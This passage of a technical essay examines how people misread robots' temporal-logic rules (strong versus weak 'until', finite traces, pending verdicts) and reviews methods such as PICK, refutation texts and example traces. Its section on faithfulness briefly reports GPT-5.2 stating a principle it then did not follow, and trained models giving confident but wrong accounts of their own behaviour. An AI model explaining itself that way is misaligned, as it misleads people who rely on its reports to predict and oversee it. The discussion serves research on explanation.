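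The other question used a formula from the earlier study of infinite traces:

G (if red then X ((not red) and X red))

If the light ever comes on in an infinite trace, it must blink forever, but in a finite trace it must never come on. If it did, there would be a last moment when it was on, and the formula would require it to be on again two moments later. Seven people missed this, five from the 2023 class, one from the 2024 class and one from the symposium group. One answer described the blinking correctly but added that the trace must have at least three states. Somebody who believes that would accept {red} { } {red}, which violates the formula, and reject { }, which satisfies it.

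The mistake could be serious for a robot's owner. If a robot described a rule of this form as "whenever I vacuum, I stop at the next moment and start again one moment later", the owner would expect short bursts of vacuuming. But if the rule applies to a shift that ends, it forbids the robot to vacuum at all.

When people wrote formulas, the commonest length error went the other way. The task was to describe a blue light that is on in the first state, off in the second, and alternates from then on. Nine people, all students, used the weak next:

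blue and G (if blue then Xw ((not blue) and Xw blue))

The one-state trace {blue} satisfies this formula, although the description requires a second state. The formula would be correct for infinite traces if it used X instead of Xw.

The last six errors were all attempts to write "Green is on in the final state" for infinite traces. The expected answer was that LTL can't express this, since an infinite trace has no final state. People wrote F G green, which is correct in LTLf, as derived above. On infinite traces, it means that from some moment on, the green light stays on forever.

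The test also included a direct question about whether G F a and F G a are equivalent on finite traces. It was one of several questions about equations, which the students got wrong 7% of the time and the symposium group 21%. Greenman and colleagues don't break those figures down by question, so it is unclear how many people knew that the two formulas are equivalent.

A rule can also limit the length of an episode without mentioning length. In their slides, Greenman and colleagues give the example `G red and Xw Xw (not red)`. It requires the red light to be on in every state, and to be off two states from now if the trace lasts that long. Only a trace of one or two states, with the light on throughout, satisfies it. In their paper, they suggest that software should show people which trace lengths a formula accepts. A robot's owner could use the same information, especially if the robot decides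 when its own shift ends, because the robot could comply with this kind of rule by stopping early.

### Which event closes the episode

"I must be docked at the end" is a correct translation of G F d on finite traces, but the robot's owner still needs to know what "the end" refers to. Suppose the robot is docked when its owner gets home at six, then goes out to clean again and is in the kitchen at midnight. It has kept its rule if the shift ends when the owner gets home, but broken it if the shift ends at midnight.

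The formula doesn't contain this information. Greenman and colleagues illustrate the point with a philosopher who is thinking in front of a bowl of ice cream. If she wants to eat it, she has to do so before it melts. In LTLf, one can let the trace end when the ice cream melts, and the rule is then very short:

G (if wants then F eats)

For infinite traces, the formula has to describe the melting, which makes it much longer. It has to state that the ice cream hasn't melted yet, that it will melt, that it will then stay melted, and that until it melts, whenever the philosopher wants to eat, she eventually eats while it is still unmelted.

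With the short formula, the deadline is wherever the trace ends. A program that translates only the formula will produce something like "whenever she wants to eat, she eventually eats", which sets no deadline, so a reader would accept a trace on which she eats a week later. An English version of an LTLf rule therefore needs to mention the event that ends the trace, and the program has to get that event from somewhere other than the formula. This may be difficult for a learned rule, because demonstrations always stop somewhere, whether or not the stopping point mattered to the demonstrator.

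### Broken or still pending

An owner often asks about a rule before the episode is over. Suppose the robot's rule for the day is F d, and it has not docked by noon. It hasn't complied yet, but it would be wrong to call the rule broken.

Runtime verification is the field that checks systems while they run. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart base the verdict on every possible continuation of the states observed so far. The verdict is "true" if every continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. They argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would be misleading. Their example is the rule that nothing bad may happen until a program has initialised. If the program has initialised without incident, the rule is true whatever happens next. If it hasn't initialised yet and nothing bad has happened, the rule could still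 turn out true or false, and anybody testing the program needs to know which situation they are in.

In *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification*, Leucker states two requirements behind this scheme. Impartiality forbids a final verdict while some continuation could still lead to a different one. Anticipation requires the final verdict as soon as all continuations lead to the same one.

For d U f, the verdict after {d} {d} is inconclusive. It becomes true if the battery is full at the next moment, and false if the robot is off its dock and the battery is not full. If the robot stays on a dead charger, the verdict remains inconclusive however long anyone watches, because the battery could always be full one moment later. The infinite trace violates the rule, but an observer can never say at any moment that the robot has just broken it. This may be another reason why people excuse a robot that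 waits forever.

When an episode ends, each rule has been either satisfied or violated. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) divides "inconclusive" verdicts into two kinds. A rule is temporarily true if ending the trace now would satisfy it but continuing could violate it. It is temporarily false if ending the trace now would violate it but continuing could satisfy it. The 2014 paper calls a rule pending if the trace so far does not satisfy it. "Pending" is most useful to an owner if it covers only temporarily false rules, which the robot can still satisfy.

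Here is how the verdicts develop if the robot starts its shift away from the dock, docks once and leaves again:

| Rule | After { } | After { } {d} | After { } {d} { } | If the shift ends there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F d | pending | kept for good | kept for good | kept |
| G F d | pending | kept so far | pending | broken |
| G (not d) | kept so far | broken | broken | broken |

The row for G F d alternates between "pending" and "kept so far" as the robot comes and goes, and stops alternating only when the shift ends. Strong until (d U f) and weak until (d W f) also get different statuses. While the robot sits on a dead charger, d U f is "pending" and d W f is "kept so far". When the shift ends, d U f is "broken" and d W f is "kept".

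Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, distinguish a complete finite trace from a finite observation of behaviour that continues. They treat "inconclusive" as the absence of a truth value so far, not as a third truth value. An owner needs to know which kind of trace they have, because the states {d} {d} violate d U f if they are a complete shift but are inconclusive if they are the first two moments of a longer one.

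This also affects what the owner expects the robot to do next. De Giacomo and colleagues describe compensation rules, which take effect when another rule is permanently violated. For example, the robot might have to send its owner a message if it breaks its docking rule. An owner who thinks F d is already broken at noon will wonder why no message has arrived.

Checking rules one at a time can give the wrong answer too. At the start of the patrolling robot's shift, its rule about visiting the kitchen is pending and the other three are kept so far. But it is already impossible to satisfy all four together. A robot that accurately reported the verdict on each rule would leave its owner thinking that it could still satisfy them all.

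The verdict also depends on which continuations are possible. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) presents a monitor that considers only the continuations that a model of the system allows, so it can reach a final verdict sooner. Suppose the charger fails in the morning and nobody can repair it before the shift ends. If the robot's model includes the failure, d U f is already broken. If the model assumes that chargers always work, the robot will keep reporting until the evening that the rule is pending, and an owner who knows about the charger will think the robot has misunderstood its own rule.

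## Wordings and examples that prevent misreading

Owners will keep interpreting a robot's rules as ordinary English, but the robot can add words or examples that leave them less to guess. Several techniques could help, though researchers developed them mostly for people who write formulas or check software.

### Spelling out the missing clause

The simplest remedy is to state what the formula settles and the usual sentence leaves open. The docking robot could add that its battery must become full, and that it may stay docked afterwards. The first addition works because of an equivalence:

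d U f = (d W f) and F f

The strong until is the weak until plus a guarantee that the second event happens. An owner who takes "until" in the weak sense gets the guarantee from the added clause. For an owner who already understood the guarantee, the clause is redundant but harmless. The second addition cancels the inference that the robot has to leave. Linguists' examples suggest that speakers can cancel this inference without contradicting themselves when the verb describes a continuing state, such as staying docked.

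An added clause can also cause a new misreading. "My battery must become full" suggests that it isn't full at the start, but d U f also allows the trace {f} { } …, on which it is. "Must be full at some point" avoids the problem. Here are possible repairs for rules that readers are likely to misunderstand:

| Formula | Usual sentence | Repaired sentence |
|---|---|---|
| d U f | I must stay docked until my battery is full. | My battery must be full at some point. Until then I must be docked, and from then on I may stay or leave. |
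| d W f | I must stay docked until my battery is full. | Until my battery is full I must be docked, even if that means forever. Once it is full, I may stay or leave. |
| if low then X d | If my battery is low, I must be docked at the next moment. | If my battery is low at the very start, I must be docked one moment later. This applies only at the start. |
| G (if low then F d) | If my battery is low, I must dock. | Whenever my battery is low, I must be docked then or later. I may dock at other times too. |
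| for every o, F (leave and holding(o)) | I must leave the store while holding everything. | For each thing, there must be a time when I leave the store holding it. I may make several trips. |
| G F d, for a shift that ends | There will always be a point in the future where I am docked. | I must be docked when my shift ends. |

The repairs are plausible, but none of the reader studies compared a usual sentence with a repaired one. The nearest evidence is that "reasonable variant" answers almost disappeared after Greenman and colleagues reworded their questions. However, the later participants were researchers, who might have understood the old wording better too.

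*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tested wordings on language models instead of people. The models judged whether a trace satisfied a constraint, such as that A happens and B happens some time later. The researchers tried several ways of describing the constraints, but none reliably improved accuracy. The models mainly struggled to keep track of events in the trace. Smaller ones began to fail when A and B were about ten steps apart, and clearer wording would not fix that. We can therefore learn little from this result about an owner who can follow the trace but misunderstands "until".

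The repair for d U f takes 23 words instead of nine, and if a robot lists ten rules at that length, its listener may stop following before the end. Kasenberg and colleagues left a longer phrase out of their shopping robot's sentences for this reason. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents*, many participants said they were unsure at first, mainly because they had to read lengthy explanations, but most said they understood quickly once they could try the interface. A robot could give the full version when the owner first hears the rule and use the usual sentence for routine answers. A repair can also be shorter than the original if the program simplifies the formula before translating it, as the last row of the table shows.

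### Refutation texts and a trace viewer

The LTL Tutor corrects misconceptions with refutation texts, which describe a mistaken belief, contradict it and explain what is true instead. In slides from 2026, Prasad and colleagues show the text for the exclusive reading. It says that learners might think x U y requires x to be false when y becomes true. It then explains that the operator is more permissive, in that y must happen and x must hold until it does, but x need not stop holding then. It ends with a trace that satisfies the formula.

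A robot could do the same by saying, "You might think I have to leave once my battery is full, but I may stay." But it has to know which belief to contradict. The Tutor waits for five errors because Prasad and colleagues wanted to avoid treating early slips as misconceptions. A robot that has just heard "why did you do that?" has no record of the owner's errors. If it guesses wrong, it corrects a mistake the owner never made and leaves the real one alone.

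The Tutor also responds to single mistakes. A learner who picks the wrong formula sees a trace that shows why it is wrong and how it relates to the correct one. For trace questions, the learner can open a viewer that displays the formula as a tree and marks, at each step of the trace, which of its parts are true. For d U f on the trace {d} {d} {f} {f} { } …, the viewer would give this information:

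| Part of the formula | Position 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | true | true | false | false | false |
| f | false | false | true | true | false |
| d U f | true | true | true | true | false |

On the trace where the robot waits forever, d is true at every step, while f and d U f are always false. These values would show an owner that waiting forever doesn't satisfy the rule, but to see why, the owner would have to notice that f never becomes true.

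Evidence that this feedback works is thin. Prasad and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schroeder and Kucera which concludes that refutation texts help people learn, but it covers other subjects. Their own paper on the Tutor reports how many questions users got wrong, not whether they improved. The 2026 slides examine improvement with a regression that predicts whether an answer is correct from the learner, the difficulty of the formula and the number of questions answered so far, and they present the result as a graph. Even if users clearly improved, the cause would be uncertain, because they get practice, example traces and refutation texts together, and no comparison group goes without one of these.

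### Judging traces with PICK

Another approach replaces the sentence with concrete cases. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, present a program called PICK (Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout). They designed it for people who ask a language model to write a formula and can't tell whether the result is right. It works like this:

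1. The user describes a rule in English, and the program obtains several candidate formulas, usually about four. They can come from one language model, from several, or from deliberate changes to a formula.
2. The program merges equivalent candidates, then looks for traces on which the remaining ones disagree. It shows the user two at a time, because research on learning suggests that people notice differences better when they see similar cases side by side.
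3. The user accepts or rejects each trace, or answers "unsure", which has no effect on the candidates.
4. If the user accepts a trace, every candidate that allows it gets an upvote and every other candidate gets a downvote. If the user rejects a trace, every candidate that allows it gets a downvote, but the others get nothing.
5. A candidate with two downvotes drops out. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until no candidates remain, or only one with enough upvotes.

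Rejections earn no upvotes because a formula could otherwise win just by being different from the formulas the user disliked. A candidate needs one upvote to win by default, but it needed four in the experiments. In early trials, Prasad and colleagues dropped candidates after a single downvote, but many participants then eliminated every candidate, so the researchers raised the threshold to two. If no candidate survives, the user learns that either all the formulas were wrong or their own answers were inconsistent.

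The docking robot could use the same procedure to find out how its owner understands "stay docked until the battery is full". The candidates would be the strong, weak and exclusive readings. Suppose the owner has the weak reading:

| Trace | Owner | d U f | d W f | d U (not d and f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {d} {d} {d} {d} … | accepts | downvote | upvote | downvote |
| {d} {d} {d, f} {d, f} … | accepts | upvote | upvote | downvote |

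The exclusive reading now has two downvotes and drops out. The strong until has only one, and there is no second trace to test it. It differs from the weak until only where d is always true and f never is, and only one trace fits that description if states list only d and f. PICK requires fewer downvotes in such cases, so the strong until also drops out and the weak until wins. The robot would learn that its owner has misread the rule, but from only one answer, which might have been a slip. It could check by describing the same case differently, for instance as a power cut that never ends.

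### What the PICK experiments found

For their LTL experiment, Prasad and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants needed programming experience and some familiarity with Boolean logic, but not with LTL, and they never saw a formula. After a tutorial with a few practice traces, they read three English sentences about a panel of coloured lights and judged traces for each one.

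People trained in LTL had written the candidate formulas for each sentence, including a correct one, in the 2022 and 2024 misconception studies. Prasad and colleagues could therefore compare the novices with these people on the same sentences. They counted a novice's result as correct if PICK ended with the correct formula.

| Sentence | Candidates | Median judgments, all participants | Median judgments, correct results only |
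|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever the red light is on, the blue light will be on then or later | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| The red light is on for zero or more states, then goes off and stays off | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| The red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first | 9 | 13 | 14 |

Across the three sentences, 56% of the novices' results were correct (84 of 150), compared with 43% of the formulas that trained participants wrote in the 2022 study (104 of 240) and 44% in the 2024 study (59 of 134). Most of the advantage came from the third sentence, where the novices did significantly better than both trained groups. The differences on the other two were not significant. Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the novices were at most ten percentage points worse than the trained participants. The test confirmed this for the three sentences combined. For individual sentences, it confirmed this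 for the second and third against the 2022 group and for the third against the 2024 group, and was otherwise inconclusive.

The comparison favours PICK, because the novices only had to guide the program to a formula already on its list, while the trained participants had to write one. Still, the novices were in much the same position as a robot's owner, with an English rule, no formula, and a set of cases to judge. Of their results, 44% were wrong.

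That figure doesn't mean novices misjudged 44% of traces. Each wrong judgment gives the correct formula a downvote, and two downvotes remove it. A reader who judges 90% of traces correctly, with independent errors, has only about a 62% chance of making at most one mistake in 13 judgments, so careless slips could account for many of the failures. None of the three sentences contained "until", so the experiment doesn't show how often novices misread that word.

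Two parallel experiments had control groups, which makes them better evidence that examples help. One used regular expressions, which describe patterns in text such as valid dates. The other used policies about who may do what in a computer system. The control groups chose from a list of candidates without judging any examples. There were 50 people in each group, and the table shows the share with the correct result:

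| Problem | Candidates only | Examples and candidates | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

People who judged examples did better on every problem, though not always significantly. None of the candidates for the date problem was correct, so people should have rejected them all, but those who only read the candidates seldom did. Hiding the candidates made no significant difference, which is encouraging for robot owners who can't read formulas.

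The main difference between PICK and a justification is whether the user or an existing formula determines what is correct. PICK looks for a formula that fits the user's intention, so it has to follow the user's judgments. The docking robot already has a formula, so if its owner accepts endless waiting, the robot has to tell them that this would break its rule.

### Explaining a verdict with the facts behind it

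A robot that has broken a rule can explain the rule by describing what went wrong. *Computer Says No* (Wickström, 2025) describes a program that does this for software tests. It translates only the parts of the formula that contributed to the failure into English and includes the values involved. For example, if B was never 3 while C was 4, the message states the requirement and adds "but it was not observed starting at state 0". When a rule applies only under some condition, the message gives that condition as a reason, as in "since A is greater than 0".

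The operators that Wickström describes include "eventually" and "always" but not "until". The equivalence above makes "until" unnecessary for the robot that waits all day on a dead charger. Its shift satisfies d W f but not F f, so a report of the same kind would need to include only that the battery had to be full at some point and never was. Owners with the weak reading overlook this requirement.

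Values also help readers notice errors in the sentence. In one of Wickström's examples, the printed formula requires B to be less than C, but the message requires B to be greater than C and reports a failure with B = 13 and C = 15. Those values break the rule in the message but satisfy the printed formula, so the misprint is presumably in the formula.

Moreira and Campos (2024), in *A Language for Explaining Counterexamples*, fill in sentence templates instead. Their example is a washing machine that must always have error code 0 or be in its error state. In the failing run, somebody overloads the machine, which sets the code to 4. They then remove some laundry, and the machine leaves the error state with the code still at 4. The completed template gives the rule, the state where it fails, and the values in that state. People who know the machine can supply phrases for it, such as that code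 0 means no error is occurring. The user gets no explanation unless someone has written a template that matches.

Explaining violations can correct only readings that are too weak. An owner with the exclusive reading misjudges runs that comply with the rule, such as when the robot charges and stays on its dock. These runs produce no error to report, so the robot would have to explain why they comply.

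*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* presents a method that finds minimal sets of facts that guarantee a verdict, whether the trace satisfies the formula or violates it. For example, suppose the robot is docked for all four moments of a shift and its battery is full for the last two. The smallest set that guarantees d U f contains the facts that the robot was docked at positions 0 and 1 and that the battery was full at position 2. The set doesn't include where the robot was after position 1, so the owner can see that it made no difference. If the battery is never full, the set that guarantees a violation contains the fact that it wasn't full at each of the four positions, and nothing about whether the robot was docked.

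### Adding examples to a sentence

A robot could use these techniques to add examples to its own sentence. It would list the likely misreadings of the formula, compute a trace that distinguishes each one from the formula, and describe one or two of those traces after stating the rule. The components are published, but nobody has tested them together.

The rules that the Tutor uses to produce wrong answers offer a starting point for the list of misreadings. They model what people write when they translate a sentence into a formula. A robot needs to know what people understand when they hear its sentence, so most of the changes have to go the other way:

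| Misconception | Tutor: from the correct formula to the wrong answer | Robot: from its formula to the owner's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated "always" | G x becomes x | x becomes G x |
| Unstated "eventually" | F x becomes x | x becomes F x |
| Exclusive until | x U (not x and y) becomes x U y | x U y becomes x U (not x and y) |
| Weak until | x U y becomes (x U y) and F y | x U y becomes x W y |

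The last row takes more than reversing the Tutor's rule. That rule adds an unnecessary "and F y", as some people do, so its "wrong" formula is equivalent to the correct one and shouldn't be marked as an error. No trace distinguishes the two formulas, so a robot that copied the rule would give no example for the weak reading. The robot has to use x W y instead.

A program can use automata to find traces that distinguish two formulas. For finite traces, Roy and Huang first search a set of short traces for one that satisfies only one of the formulas. If there is none, they convert each formula into an automaton that reads a trace one state at a time and accepts or rejects it at the end. They then run the two automata together and look for a trace that only one accepts.

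The automaton for d U f has three conditions:

- It is *waiting* at the start, and remains so while the robot is docked and the battery is not full.
- It becomes *satisfied* for good as soon as the battery is full.
- It becomes *violated* for good if, while it is waiting, the robot is off the dock and the battery is not full.

The automaton for d W f is the same, except that it also accepts a trace that ends while it is waiting. The two therefore disagree on exactly those traces where the robot is docked throughout and the battery is never full. The shortest is {d}, a shift that lasts one moment. For the exclusive reading, the shortest is {d, f}, another one-moment shift, in which the robot is on its dock with a full battery. These traces are correct but would baffle an owner, so the program should prefer slightly longer ones that resemble a real day:

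- {d} {d} {d} {d}, which breaks the rule
- {d} {d} {d, f} {d, f}, which keeps it

The robot stays on the dock throughout both, and they differ only in whether the battery fills. The robot could describe them like this:

"I must stay docked until my battery is full. If I wait on a dead charger all day, I break this rule. If I stay docked after my battery fills, I still follow the rule."

At 35 words, this version is longer than the repaired sentence in the first table. An owner may find it easier to apply because it describes situations they can picture, but that is a guess until someone compares the two.

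Examples may not improve accuracy, since drawing example paths did not make people significantly more accurate in the study by Hurley and colleagues. However, those participants had to invent the examples themselves. Here the program chooses examples to expose a particular misreading, and it states the correct verdict.

When there are more than two misreadings to rule out, the robot needs a way to limit the number of examples. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) compares one formula with several alternatives. It generates traces that only that formula accepts, and others that it rejects but at least one alternative accepts, up to a fixed number of traces. A single trace that only the formula accepts would rule out every alternative. No such trace exists for d U f when its weak reading, d W f, is an alternative, because every trace that satisfies d U f also satisfies d W f. The robot will therefore always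 need an example that breaks the rule.

### What a few examples leave open

Two examples rule out two misreadings, but they don't determine the rule's meaning. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) investigates when a finite set of examples can determine a formula's meaning. Each example is a trace marked as satisfying or violating the formula. A set of examples *characterises* a formula within a family if every other formula in the family that fits all the examples is equivalent to it.

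For traces that end, there are six largest sets of operators for which examples can characterise every formula built from the set. All six are quite limited. None includes "until", and none includes both "and" and "or". Even combining "eventually" with "and" produces formulas that examples cannot characterise. Using infinite traces as examples helps with formulas built from "next", "and" and "or", but not with those built from "eventually" and "and".

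For the docking rule, the problem is easy to see. Suppose the robot gives any number of examples, and the longest has N states, at positions 0 to N − 1. Consider this formula:

(d U f) or (the battery is full at position N)

The new formula agrees with d U f on every example because every example ends before position N. If a longer trace has the robot off its dock from the start and its battery first full at position N, the trace satisfies the new formula but violates d U f. Adding more or longer examples doesn't rule out a formula like this, because N can be made larger.

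An owner is unlikely to believe that the rule lapses if the battery is full at moment 5,000, and the robot needs only one distinguishing trace for each misreading on its list. But that list comes largely from people who had studied LTL. An owner whose misreading never appeared in those studies may agree with both examples and still misunderstand the rule.

ten Cate and colleagues offer a partial way out with *schematic examples*, which are patterns that stand for many traces at once. A pattern can leave open how long a phase lasts, or what happens during it. They prove that schematic examples can characterise every formula in a larger family than ordinary finite examples can. That family still excludes "until", but three patterns are enough for d U f:

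- Kept: the robot is docked for any number of moments, perhaps none. Then the battery is full. After that, anything may happen.
- Broken: the robot is docked for the whole shift, and the battery is never full.
- Broken: the robot is docked for any number of moments, perhaps none, with the battery not full. Then it is off the dock and the battery is still not full. After that, anything may happen.

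Every possible shift fits exactly one of these patterns, so a formula that agrees with all three must be equivalent to d U f. The patterns correspond to the three conditions of the automaton. They also make clear, without using the word "until", whether the robot may wait all day on a dead charger and whether it has to leave once charged.

A picture can convey the same information. In *What's in a Name?*, Li, Gurushankar and colleagues (2023) think that sets of satisfying and violating traces are not enough for understanding a formula. Their program, ltl2timeline, draws all the satisfying traces as one or more timelines. For "eventually a", the timeline has a stage without a that can repeat any finite number of times, then a moment with a, then a grey box in which anything may happen forever. A timeline for d U f would have the same shape, with the robot docked during the first stage. The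 owner would need a screen, and would have to learn that the first stage can't repeat forever but the grey box does. An owner who missed that convention could mistake the formula for the weak until as easily from the picture as from the sentence.

Not every rule will have a set of patterns as short as the one for d U f. Ten Cate and colleagues believe that some LTL formulas can't be characterised by any finite set of schematic examples, though they haven't proved it.

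## Is a misread justification useless or misleading?

Some owners will misread a robot's rule no matter what clauses and examples the robot adds. Suppose one of them asks the docking robot why it didn't come when called, and it replies that it must stay docked until its battery is full. The owner will use this answer to predict what the robot will do on other nights, so we can judge the justification by comparing those predictions with the ones the owner would have made without it.

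A justification is *useless* if it doesn't help the reader predict what the agent will do. It is *misleading* if it makes the reader's predictions worse or makes the reader confident of something false. A justification that leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the reader surer of a wrong one fits both definitions. It counts as misleading, because a reader who had stayed unsure might have checked the prediction.

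### Scoring an explanation by predictions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested language models' explanations in a similar way. They asked whether people who read a model's explanation of one answer could infer its answers to related questions. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer, so the explanation was misleading about GPT-4 even though it was factually correct. Across the study's yes-or-no questions, about 80% of such inferences were right. How plausible people found an explanation did not correlate with how accurate their inferences were.

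That figure doesn't show how well people would have done with no explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, include this baseline in their measure:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

A gain of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 means it makes no difference, and a negative gain means it makes predictions worse. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, using other language models as the predictors. The average gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the models tested. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men when the alternative was to swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal.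 When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

Unlike GPT-5.2, which didn't follow the principle it had stated, the docking robot follows its rule, so any wrong prediction must come from how the owner reads the sentence. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can fail in this way. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model's raw weights, which determine everything it does but which nobody can read.

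### A hundred nights on the dock

In an example with invented numbers, the owner spills something every evening for 100 evenings and calls the robot while its battery is half full. On 90 evenings the charger works, and the robot stays docked until its battery is full. On the other 10 the charger is dead. The robot's rule, d U f, forbids it to wait forever or to leave before its battery is full, so it stays docked and signals another robot to bring a spare battery pack.

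Each night, the owner knows whether the charger works and makes one prediction. If the charger works, the owner predicts whether the robot will come or stay docked. If the charger is dead, the owner predicts whether the robot will just wait or send for the battery pack.

An owner who reads the rule correctly gets all 100 nights right. An owner with the weak reading also expects the robot to stay docked while it charges, but thinks that it may wait on a dead charger forever. That reading allows the robot to send for power but gives it no reason to, so the owner expects it to wait and is wrong on 10 nights. Whether the justification has helped this owner depends on what they would have predicted if the robot had told them nothing:

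| Owner | Wrong nights if told nothing | Wrong nights after misreading the rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the robot, guesses every night | 50 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Knows the robot's routine, expects it to wait as usual when the charger is dead | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Knows the robot's routine, guesses when the charger is dead | 5 | 10 | −1 |

The same misreading helps the newcomer, makes no difference to the second owner's accuracy, and harms the third owner. So the objection that a rough model of the robot is better than none is correct for the newcomer. But on nights when the charger is dead, even the newcomer makes 10 wrong predictions instead of about five. The newcomer's average still improves because those nights are rare.

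To see how much depends on their frequency, let q be the share of nights when the charger is dead. Let a be the share of ordinary nights on which an owner who was told nothing would be wrong, and b the same for nights with a dead charger. That owner is wrong on a share (1 − q)a + qb of all nights, and the owner who misreads the rule on a share q. The misread rule therefore improves the owner's predictions overall only if

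q < a / (1 + a − b)

For the newcomer, a and b are both one half, so the misread rule helps if the charger is dead on fewer than half of all nights. For an owner who would be wrong on a tenth of ordinary nights and half of the others, it helps if the charger is dead on fewer than one night in six. If a is 0, the misread rule can't improve on what the owner already knows.

Studies with language models have found similar patterns. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained models to explain their own unusual behaviour, and other models used the explanations to predict what the trained models would do if the circumstances changed. The explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training that brings a model's behaviour into line with its stated rules. The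 training raised the accuracy of a predictor that had not seen the rules from 73.0% to 78.5%, so there was less for explanations to add. Similarly, if a robot has a regular routine, its owner has less need for a justification on ordinary nights.

The exclusive reading produces errors on different nights. If the robot stays on its dock after charging on 60 of the 100 nights, an owner who expects it to leave will be wrong 60 times, but will probably notice within a day or two. Rarer errors affect the average less but take longer to discover. If the charger is dead on one night in ten, at random, an owner with the weak reading has a 48% chance of getting through the first week without seeing it happen.

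The weak reader is also worse off than a reader who notices that the sentence leaves the question open. Chen and colleagues let readers answer that an explanation doesn't settle a case, and they measure accuracy only on the cases it does settle. An owner who thinks "I don't know what it does when the charger is dead" makes no mistake on those nights and has a reason to ask.

### The argument against a misread justification

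The example suggests a general argument:

1. A justification works by conveying a rule to the reader.
2. The reader acts on the rule as they read it.
3. The rule as they read it differs from the rule the robot follows.
4. So the reader acts on a rule that the robot doesn't follow, and the justification has failed.

The idea that a justification should convey a rule fits Pat Langley's account of why robots should give justifications. In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (2019), Langley argues that people will not widely accept intelligent agents until the agents can communicate their decisions in ways that convince us they share our aims. In Langley's example, a driver speeds, runs red lights and even drives on the pavement to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver later explains that the friend's life seemed to be in danger, and that this mattered more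 than traffic laws. Without the explanation, a bystander would see only reckless driving. Langley also insists that an agent give the reasons that actually led to its decision, not plausible ones made up afterwards.

This is a good case for robots that cite their rules, and it partly holds even when the owner misreads them, because a stated rule gives the owner something to dispute. On the first night with a dead charger, an owner with the weak reading sees the robot do something they didn't think the rule required, and can ask about it. If the robot had told them nothing, they might not realise there was anything to ask.

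Langley defines explainable agency as the ability to provide reasons on request, which doesn't guarantee that the listener receives the right ones. Langley also wants agents to express their reasons understandably, with no more detail than the listener needs. Short sentences with "until" seem to meet this requirement, because owners find them easy to understand. Langley proposes experiments to test whether an agent that can explain its decisions and follow norms will give acceptable justifications. Acceptability is too low a standard if the aim is for the owner to know the rule, because the owner with the weak reading accepts the robot's answer and is still wrong on 10 nights.

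One could object that the owner asked about one evening, and the robot explained that evening correctly. Its battery was half full, and leaving would have broken the rule on its strong, weak and exclusive readings. The owner now knows why the robot didn't come, even if they have misunderstood the general rule. If that was all they wanted to know, the justification succeeded.

The defence fails when the charger is dead. Suppose a second robot wakes the owner by arriving at night with a battery pack, and the owner asks the docking robot why it called the second robot. It replies, as before, that it must stay docked until its battery is full. This doesn't explain the call to an owner with the weak reading, since the robot could have kept the rule by waiting. People are presumably most likely to ask "why?" when something surprises them, and the robot will surprise this owner on exactly the nights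 when the two readings lead to different behaviour. So a dead charger may account for far more than a tenth of the owner's questions.

Follow-up questions can correct a misreading, and Kasenberg and colleagues designed their shopping robot to answer them. If the owner of the docking robot asks why it couldn't wait, it can answer that its battery would never have been full. But an owner who is sure they have understood has no reason to ask, and a follow-up answer may repeat the ambiguous word "until". For example, if the owner asked in advance what the robot would do if the charger were dead, it might say that it would stay docked until its battery was full.

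Having the robot question the owner may work better. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an earlier study by Chromik and colleagues in which explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. Participants rated their understanding lower after being tested on it. A robot could have the same effect by asking its owner, before a charger fails, what it should do about a dead one.

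### Whether readers act on the rule they read

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Participants first saw only GPT-4's answer to a related question, then its explanation as well, and wrote down how they made each prediction. Their comments suggest that explanations helped most when the new question depended on a criterion that the explanation stated. Participants would then quote or paraphrase the criterion and apply it, which supports the idea that readers act on a rule as they understand it.

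The explanations helped less when the new question changed a condition they didn't address, as a dead charger would. Some even led people to abandon correct predictions. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth call such explanations persuasive but not diagnostic.

Overall, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 0.05 on the scale used by Mayne and colleagues, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

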